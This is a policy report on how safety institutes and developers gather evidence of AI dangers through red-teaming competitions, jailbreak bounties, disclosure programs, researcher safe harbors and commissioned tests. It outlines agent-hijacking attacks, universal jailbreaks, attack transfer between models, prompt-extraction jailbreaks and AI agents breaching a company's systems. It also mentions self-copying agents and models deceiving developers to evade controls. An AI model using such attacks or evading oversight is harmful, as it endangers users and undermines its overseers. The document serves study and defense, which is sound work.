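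CAISI also noted that some attacks that beat one model worked on others. The researchers took the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An institute with little time for testing would do better to collect attacks on the model that is hardest to attack, because many of them will work on the others too.

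In a competition with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks. One family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In four of the families, a single person had contributed every attack. A handful of participants therefore supplied much of the useful information, and a government that wants these results may need a crowd mainly to find those few people.

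CAISI helped design the analysis and expects to use the data, including participants' strategies, to improve its own security tests and advise on later competitions. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, whereas CAISI and UK AISI received everything. The two institutes can therefore compare attacks across companies in more detail than any single developer can. CAISI already knew about hijacking, having tested DeepSeek's models for it with its own methods, but the competition gave it a large supply of new attacks that participants had adapted to the latest models.

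The percentages are poor estimates of how often criminals hijack agents in practice. Participants could see the conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to cause, an advantage real attackers rarely have. But participants had only one turn to succeed. The organizers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use.

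### Paying for one rare result

Neither competition tested whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers have addressed that risk themselves, mainly through bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful questions. Developers care most about these jailbreaks because a person trying to make a weapon needs answers to a series of questions, and a method that works on only one would not help much.

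Anthropic's first bounty for unreleased safeguards was invite-only and ran through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programs. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants attacked a model protected by classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it over two months, and that nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one method. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which makes the result less impressive.

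Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. The safeguards held for five days, but four participants got answers to all eight questions during the last two days. The timing suggests that the prizes helped, though participants had also had more time to practice by then.

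Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration, so Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of attack, and most participants received nothing. Bounties appeal to developers economically mainly because failed attempts cost them almost nothing in prizes but still count as evidence that their safeguards work. Bounties are less attractive to specialists who can sell their time elsewhere, and a developer that receives no winning entry cannot easily tell whether its safeguards are strong or those specialists stayed away.

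Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the first bounty's all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The public demonstration's results support this objection. Anthropic classified only one of the four winning entries as a universal jailbreak and another as borderline. The other two winners also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the definition. An official who heard only that one universal jailbreak was found would have underestimated how often the safeguards failed.

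Later bounties offered more money, as the following table shows.

| Program | Task | Top reward | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Ten questions on weapons, one method | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 | Anyone |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreak of newer classifiers | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
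| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry, one prompt | $25,000 | Vetted applicants |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five questions on biology, one prompt | $25,000 | Vetted applicants |
| OpenAI, ongoing from July 2026 | Universal jailbreak of biology safeguards | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |

Anthropic (2025) used its May program to test safeguards it was preparing for more dangerous models, and moved the participants to Claude Opus 4 at its launch. Its next generation of classifiers did better still. In 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic found one high-risk weakness in them and no universal jailbreak.

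OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts, which partly answers Willison's objection. In 2026 the company replaced its short campaigns with a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The increase might mean the safeguards had become harder to beat, or that too few good people were applying. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement, and participants in its successor must sign one too.

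OpenAI also runs a public bounty for AI safety problems, launched in March 2026. Its rules cover attacks that hijack an agent at least half the time, but exclude jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). A member of the public can therefore earn money by reporting a way to hijack a shopping agent, but has to pass vetting and promise secrecy before reporting a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a pathogen.

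### Who hears about it

Governments see much less of the bounties than of the competitions. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who looks for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organization FAR.AI, found that the bounties' nondisclosure agreements can stop participants indefinitely from telling governments or other developers what they found. Anthropic's weapons-related bounty program requires participants to get the company's consent before disclosing even weaknesses it has already fixed. If a method also works on a competitor's model, the finder may not be free to warn the competitor.

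The companies have a real reason for secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be dangerous, but this reason does not apply to a confidential report to a safety institute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception for governments, which would be a small burden for a developer that intended to inform them anyway.

They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria, when a serious finding would embarrass the developers. They have an interest in this themselves, because FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments and has found universal jailbreaks in models from all the leading companies. Still, the programs' terms clearly show the conflict of interest they describe.

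At other companies, an outsider may not find anyone to report to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no disclosure program or exclude jailbreaks from it. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

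In June 2026 a report did reach the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In response, the government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1.

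Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. When the company tested less capable models, including some from competitors, many could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The company also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the outsiders' report showed the government that a safeguard had failed, but officials needed the comparison with other models to learn whether the failure gave attackers anything new.

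Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, so that developers and governments can discuss them in the same terms. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily the attacker could learn the method. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

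Anthropic also pledged to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the safeguards built in response. Bounty reports could reach officials this way, but the pledge is voluntary and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. Its new bounty-style program for cyber jailbreaks is unpaid but much more open than its program for weapons-related jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. They attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5, which seems likely, since biological weapons are at least as dangerous as cyberattacks.

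A more direct solution would be for the government to collect the reports itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and decide what to make public. Officials would then not have to depend on each developer's judgment of its own failures.

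Governments, however, already do some of this work without bounty hunters for the safeguards that matter most. UK AISI tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that British and American government teams later worked with the company and built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But most governments have no institute that could do the same.

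### Why a weakness in a safeguard is hard to close

Bounties come from the software industry, where they work well. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's ordinary security bounty had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities in three years. A software bug usually sits in a particular piece of code. An engineer can reproduce it, correct the code, check that the attack no longer works and send users an update. The process is so well established that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a guide to it, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*.

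In September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI, examined how well the process for disclosing software vulnerabilities suits AI safeguards. It drew partly on UK AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan challenge, according to Professional Security, so the institute had learned from the competition about handling reports as well as about models. It broadly welcomed the new bounties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, it advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, look for and deal with weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

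They also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a program does not by itself make a model safer. They left hard questions open, including how to fix the weaknesses people report, how to judge how severe those weaknesses are without knowing where the model will be used, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models.

These questions are difficult because a model's refusals come from training, so there is no single faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. If a developer blocks only the wording in a report, hundreds of variations can still work. Blocking more broadly also stops legitimate requests, which a software patch does not normally do. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often.

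Fixes are harder to confirm because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed, although nobody had necessarily fixed anything. A single failed attack after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update worked. OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking attack work at least half the time makes reports easier to check, but an attacker who can try thousands of times does not need an attack that reliable.

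In the second Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so part of this growth came from small changes to old attacks. But developers still have to defend against these altered versions, because each one worked.

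Anthropic, like many software companies, pays only the first person to report a given security bug. This rule is harder to apply to safeguards, because it is hard to say whether a reworded attack is a duplicate or a new discovery, and a developer that paid for each version could keep paying indefinitely. Paying only for universal jailbreaks limits the cost, but it leaves people who find narrower weaknesses with little reason to report them.

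Google has argued that bounties are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. The Fable 5 repair, which took about two weeks, supports them. But both claims can be true, because a developer may block a reported method quickly and still be unable to show that no similar one exists. Anthropic says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and its severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that can't be fixed soon. When a developer reports a fix, officials therefore need to know whether anyone tried variations of the attack afterward and how many harmless requests the new safeguard blocks.

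### Paying people to write tests

Some bounties reward outsiders for designing tasks for models to attempt. In December 2023 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, asked the public for ideas, detailed specifications and finished tasks. It wanted tasks that would take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than twenty. The tasks also had to make it easy to check that a model had not failed because of a bug or succeeded through a loophole.

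The tasks could cover subjects that the competitions left out. METR's examples were finding security vulnerabilities in a network and an agent copying itself onto a new server, which would matter a great deal if a developer lost control of the agent. People can write such tasks without extracting a dangerous recipe or having access to an unreleased model.

Under its later terms, METR offered $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete a submitted task, so a good twenty-hour task would earn $6,000. This encouraged people to submit the long, difficult tasks that METR lacked, but it also gave them a reason to overestimate how long the tasks would take. In a smaller call for debugging problems, METR paid contributors $60 for each hour they spent preparing an example, with a minimum of $200. Contributors earned nothing extra for harder problems, so METR had to set a standard of difficulty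 in its rules.

A test writer earns the same whether the model passes or fails, and so has less reason than a bounty hunter to exaggerate a danger. Tests can also stay useful for longer, because an institute can give the same task to each new model to see whether abilities have grown, while an attack may stop working when a developer changes its safeguards. But METR or a government must keep replacing tasks as models learn to do them easily or the answers appear in training data. METR has nevertheless paused its bounty indefinitely.

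UK AISI has also asked outsiders to submit tests. A safety institute can learn more from a good test than its author could, because it can also run the test on unreleased models. The author might be a network engineer who has never worked with an AI developer or held a security clearance.

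## How can an independent researcher test a model and report a danger?

People who enter a competition or bounty program have the organizers' permission to attack a model, but most independent researchers have no such permission. Before testing, they have to accept the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid the tests most likely to reveal a serious danger.

### What the terms of service forbid

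A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with a model, and its terms of service make that list legally binding. The developer can close the account of anyone who breaks the policy, or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found that the terms for popular systems prohibited jailbreaks and much other research into sensitive flaws, whatever the researcher's motive. A chemist who tests a model by disguising a request for a toxic compound as a factory checklist would break the rules just by running the test.

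Companies do not always enforce these rules. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but they also knew of good-faith researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so their evidence does not show how common this was.

In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist who later worked on the safe harbor paper, reported that Midjourney's system reproduced other people's images. Midjourney banned Southen twice and added to its terms a threat of legal action against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees.

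Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same model. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers therefore choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images or software tools, or share their results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do safety research, so it cannot show how many others gave up. If the pattern is general, governments will hear least about the dangerous abilities that particularly concern them.

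Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and testing it on their own computers. This was one reason so much early research used Meta's Llama models. But testing an open-weight model does not help an official who wants to know about a closed one.

### The law on hacking and copyright

The most likely penalty is account suspension, but two American laws add to the risk. Under one of them, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue a person who uses its computers without authorization or exceeds the access it has granted. It is unclear how far this applies to someone who only types unusual prompts into a chatbot.

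Some violations of the act are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy may not cover a researcher who tests whether a model gives accurate advice about poisons, because such advice may not be a security flaw in the usual sense. The policy also does not stop a company from suing. Some material, especially certain images, is illegal to generate even for research.

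The other law is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose section 1201 generally prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers feared that getting past a model's safeguards might count as circumvention. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hamper lawful uses during the next three years (Federal Register, 2024).

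In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics wanted it to cover research into AI trustworthiness more generally. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters emphasizing the value of such work. Two of the opponents, organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, objected that the exemption could extend to any disc player containing AI.

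In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended denying the exemption. She accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change.

The Register also thought that the research probably did not violate section 1201. A banned researcher who opens a new account uses valid credentials, so this does not count as circumvention. Filters and refusal training do not control access in the legal sense, because an almost infinite variety of prompts gets through them in ordinary use. The system also processes a jailbreak the same way as any other prompt. She thought an exemption could even do harm by implying that research outside its terms was illegal.

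The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on these decisions, supported the exemption. It agreed with most of the Register's legal analysis but thought section 1201 could prohibit one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model reveal hidden instructions its developer has trained it to keep secret. NTIA also believed academics who said the law had discouraged them. Its *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) had already called for the government to help independent evaluators get access.

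The Register wanted concrete examples of research that people had abandoned for fear of section 1201, and found none. The closest example was a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. But the researchers did not say that copyright law had deterred them, and they had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. This standard is hard to meet, because studies that people were afraid to start leave little evidence. Still, the Register was right that changing copyright law would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

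The denial still gave researchers a useful official opinion that ordinary jailbreak prompts are unlikely to violate section 1201. A court could disagree, as NTIA partly did. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to return with better evidence.

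The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes and gives supporters until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to remove these risks by making two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, would be a promise not to sue anyone whose good-faith research followed the developer's disclosure rules. The developer would waive any conflicting terms of service, treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and make no claim under section 1201. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

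But a promise not to sue would not have protected Southen's accounts. Longpre and colleagues therefore also proposed a technical safe harbor, in which the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. Universities, nonprofits or a government program could review researchers in advance, give them traceable access, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers studying Meta's social media data. A developer that did not want to delegate the review could offer an appeals process with published criteria and decisions.

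In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had opened to research, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

The most important condition concerns who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic kept that decision entirely to themselves, so a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw the researcher's protection. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct afterward, in court if necessary.

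Developers have good reasons to want limits, because a request for help with a nerve agent looks much the same in the logs whether it comes from a researcher or a terrorist, and anyone can claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, so malicious users would gain nothing from it. This is more persuasive about lawsuits, which happen after the event, than about suspensions, because no court can take back a recipe that a model has already supplied. For weapons research, it seems safer to review people before they test than to hear their appeals later, although this would exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them.

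### Which developers have adopted it

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what these terms covered. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then took the idea to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. Almost a year after the original proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

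In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to take no legal action against researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms, and supports them if a third party makes a claim against them (HackerOne, 2026). Under HackerOne's guidance, this protection also covers attempts to get past safeguards, and companies should not judge good faith on their own or withdraw protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to best practice in security research.

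This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the announcement did not name any AI developer that had adopted it. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, yet the bounty policy it published there in May 2026 still left good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination". The policy also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty. Anthropic welcomes reports of them at a separate email address, but the policy does not make clear whether its safe harbor covers the people who send them.

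Some developers also run researcher access programs, which may offer free or cheaper use of their models, or deeper access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had such programs in early 2024. These programs lower the cost of research, but the developer chooses which researchers get in. Longpre and colleagues found that applicants without personal connections at a company sometimes got no reply, and worried that companies would favor people who shared their views. Free credits also do not protect a researcher who breaks the usage policy.

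### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the startup Cathedral raised the question of what counts as good faith. Cathedral was founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

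The agents were working under Anthropic's bounty program. They accessed meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organizations, and that American companies should take this as a warning.

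Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside product. Cathedral saw some customers' business contact details and basic account records, but no model weights, AI system code or conversations with models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

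Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

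Anthropic's policy of May 2026, which may have changed by October, required researchers to go no further than necessary to prove that a flaw existed, to avoid deliberately reading communications, and to keep no data. A researcher might need to open one salary record to prove the flaw was real, but searching through many would be hard to justify. The policy also barred researchers from telling third parties about a flaw without Anthropic's written permission. The public accounts do not show how much Cathedral's agents opened or kept, or whether Anthropic had agreed to disclosure before the Post saw a draft of the report.

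A company can let researchers attack its own systems, but usually not a supplier's software. HackerOne's AI safe harbor, for example, covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who follows a weakness from one company's network into another's software may therefore lose protection partway through a test. AI agents make this more likely because they can move between systems faster than a person can check the rules.

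Stamos agrees with Cathedral that the flaw is important, but that does not prove that the researchers obeyed the rules. Neither company is a neutral judge of whether they did, because Cathedral sells defenses against this kind of attack and Anthropic had reason to play down an embarrassing intrusion. Under its own policy, Anthropic would still decide alone whether Cathedral deserved protection.

Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion. Without Cathedral, the officials would probably not have known about this way into a leading developer's systems. However, they learned about the company's office security, not the abilities of its models.

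### What a good flaw report contains

A researcher who finds a flaw must persuade a busy stranger that it is real. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and others, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaws, with legal protection for researchers, and for a shared system that passes reports to everyone affected. HackerOne lists the paper among the foundations of its safe harbor.

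The following invented report shows the kind of information such a form collects. It is about a cooking assistant that suggests peanuts to people with a peanut allergy.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name and email address, not for publication |
| System | Cooking assistant, version 2.1, public website, default settings |
| Date of tests | December 1, 2026 |
| Rule broken | The assistant must not suggest foods to which the user is allergic |
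| Flaw | It obeys the rule in conversation but ignores it when the user asks for a shopping list |
| Steps to repeat it | State a peanut allergy, then ask for a shopping list for a noodle dinner; full conversations attached |
| Frequency | Peanuts in 14 of 20 shopping lists, and in none of 20 ordinary replies |
| Possible harm | A serious allergic reaction; no known injuries |
| Other systems | A rival assistant made the same mistake in 6 of 20 attempts |
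| People informed | Both developers, on December 2 |
| Publication | Summary after 90 days, or sooner if both developers agree |

The version and date matter because the developer may change the assistant before anyone reads the report. The 20 ordinary replies show that the shopping list causes the failures, and the developer can check a repair against the original failure count. The entry on possible harm separates what might happen from what has happened, which an official needs to know to decide how urgently to act.

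The result from the rival assistant shows why a report may need to reach more than one company. Other developers' models may have the same flaw, and a business that has built a product on the model may be affected without knowing it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a coordination center that would send each report to the relevant developers and other affected parties. The researcher would not have to find the right contact at every company, and one developer's delay would not stop the others from learning of the flaw.

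Ninety days of secrecy is probably enough for a problem with a cooking assistant. That may be too short for the chemist's checklist trick, because the developer may still have no complete fix by then, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In such cases, developers can reasonably object to publishing the exact wording, even after the deadline. The chemist could still publish the type of request, the success rate and the developer's response.

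### How to reach the authorities

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Each report gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

The definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The chemist's discovery would probably not qualify. The office must produce anonymized annual summaries starting in January 2027, so the state has not yet had to disclose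 how much the public uses the channel.

The EU AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU AI Act in any official EU language and answer the office's questions, all without revealing who they are. The tool mainly serves people with a professional connection to a developer, who may know about a concealed test result or an ignored warning. It is less suited to an outsider who only has a chatbot account, because they usually have evidence about the model's behavior but not about whether the company broke the law.

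Outsiders can reach the AI Office indirectly through the EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model appears to meet the conditions for the act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The panel must include the facts and its reasons in the alert, and the Commission can then use its powers to investigate. The chemist cannot issue an alert but could take the evidence to a panel member, who would be better able to judge it than staff at a general complaints desk. Little is publicly known about how often people have used the whistleblower tool or what has happened as a result, partly because the reports are confidential.

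Researchers can also use public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions about harm or near-harm from AI systems, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains a separate database of weaknesses in AI systems. Officials can search all of these without anyone's permission and may notice the same failure in several products. But the incident collections depend heavily on events that journalists have already covered, and it is unsafe to post a working method of getting weapons advice in any public database.

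## Whom do governments commission to test models?

Governments commission both large consulting firms and small specialist nonprofits to test models. Officials choose what to test and agree in advance to receive the report, whereas an independent researcher has to find an official willing to read the results. Governments have commissioned tests for risks that independent researchers rarely study, including biological weapons and loss of control.

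### Ways to buy or borrow expertise

A procurement contract pays for work the government has specified, such as a set of test questions, and officials can reject work that falls short. A grant supports a project the recipient has largely designed, so it suits new ideas but gives officials less control. Under a research agreement, two organizations share methods, data or staff time, and neither has to pay the other. A consortium is a similar arrangement among many organizations.

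One organization can have several of these relationships. METR, for example, has a paid contract to help the EU AI Office develop its methods for assessing loss of control. It is also a partner of UK AISI, which it lists among its funders, and belongs to the AI safety consortium that NIST convened. Membership lets METR take part in discussions about methods, but it does not mean that METR tests models for the US government.

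Governments can also borrow staff through secondments, in which an employer temporarily lends an employee to another organization. In May 2024, UK AISI announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart that would create routes for secondments between them. Secondments between governments spread skills, because staff return with what they have learned, but the lender has to manage without them in the meantime.

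The European Commission has consulted outsiders more loosely. From September 2024 to June 2025, its Joint Research Centre (JRC) coordinated a pool of experts from around the world. They worked on how to decide whether a model is general-purpose and when it might pose a systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their work informed the Commission's guidelines on which developers have duties under the act, according to JRC (2025). The Commission's AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators. Its members are the people and organizations that agreed to join when they took part in workshops in December 2024 or April 2025, so membership does not prove that someone can test a model well.

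### When a government should write its own tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get a test written. A safety institute can write the test alone, which keeps it secret and independent of developers but is expensive and does not build expertise elsewhere. It can write the test with contractors, which adds specialist knowledge but requires more coordination. It can give grants to outsiders, who are freer to experiment but harder to supervise. Or it can leave the test to the developer, which has the expertise and the model but also a reason to prefer an easy test.

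The first question in choosing whom to commission is who can write the test. The answer depends on how rare the necessary knowledge is, whether the work requires classified information, how much access to the model it takes, and what it costs. The next questions are which of the capable candidates would be quickest, whose interests are closest to the public's, and whether the government would notice if the test didn't work.

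Thurnherr and colleagues would have the government itself write tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, even to someone with full access to its weights. The work could require secret information, and the harm could be enormous. To test whether a model helps novices by explaining public information, they would have the government fund several outside groups to design uplift studies, because few people have the right skills and there are many possible routes to a weapon. They might also have it require developers to write tests that others can verify. They recommend the same approach for black-box tests of whether a model helps with hacking.

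They also warn against overestimating the need for secrecy. Much of the work on biological risk tests whether a model can explain a method or troubleshoot an experiment, and the people who write such tests don't need a security clearance.

The memo's contributors included staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, both of which evaluate models, so some of them stood to gain from a larger market for outside tests. Its advice to keep the most dangerous work inside the government runs against that interest, which makes the advice more credible. The harder problem is that officials might not notice a bad test. Only someone who understands the subject would, so a government that contracts out the writing of tests still needs its own experts. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly acknowledge that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was made.

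### The EU's tender

The EU AI Office has contracted out more of this work in a single program than any other body described here. In July 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance in monitoring developers and assessing the risks of their models. The official notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, divides the work into six separate contracts. Five cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software, cloud computing support and methods for testing models as agents on complex tasks.

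In each of the five risk lots, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and how much risk is too much. They write new tests that are "private to the Commission" and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also draw up a standard procedure and a reporting template, and regularly brief the office on new models, incidents and ways of eliciting models' abilities. The office can order complex work, such as red teaming or an uplift study, as needed. The amount of each kind of work varies by lot.

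| Risk | Contractors that have announced a role |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| Cyberattacks | Capgemini (leader), Wavestone, and France's national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE) |
| Loss of control | METR, which does not name the lot |
| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red teaming |
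| Sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI and society interact | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |

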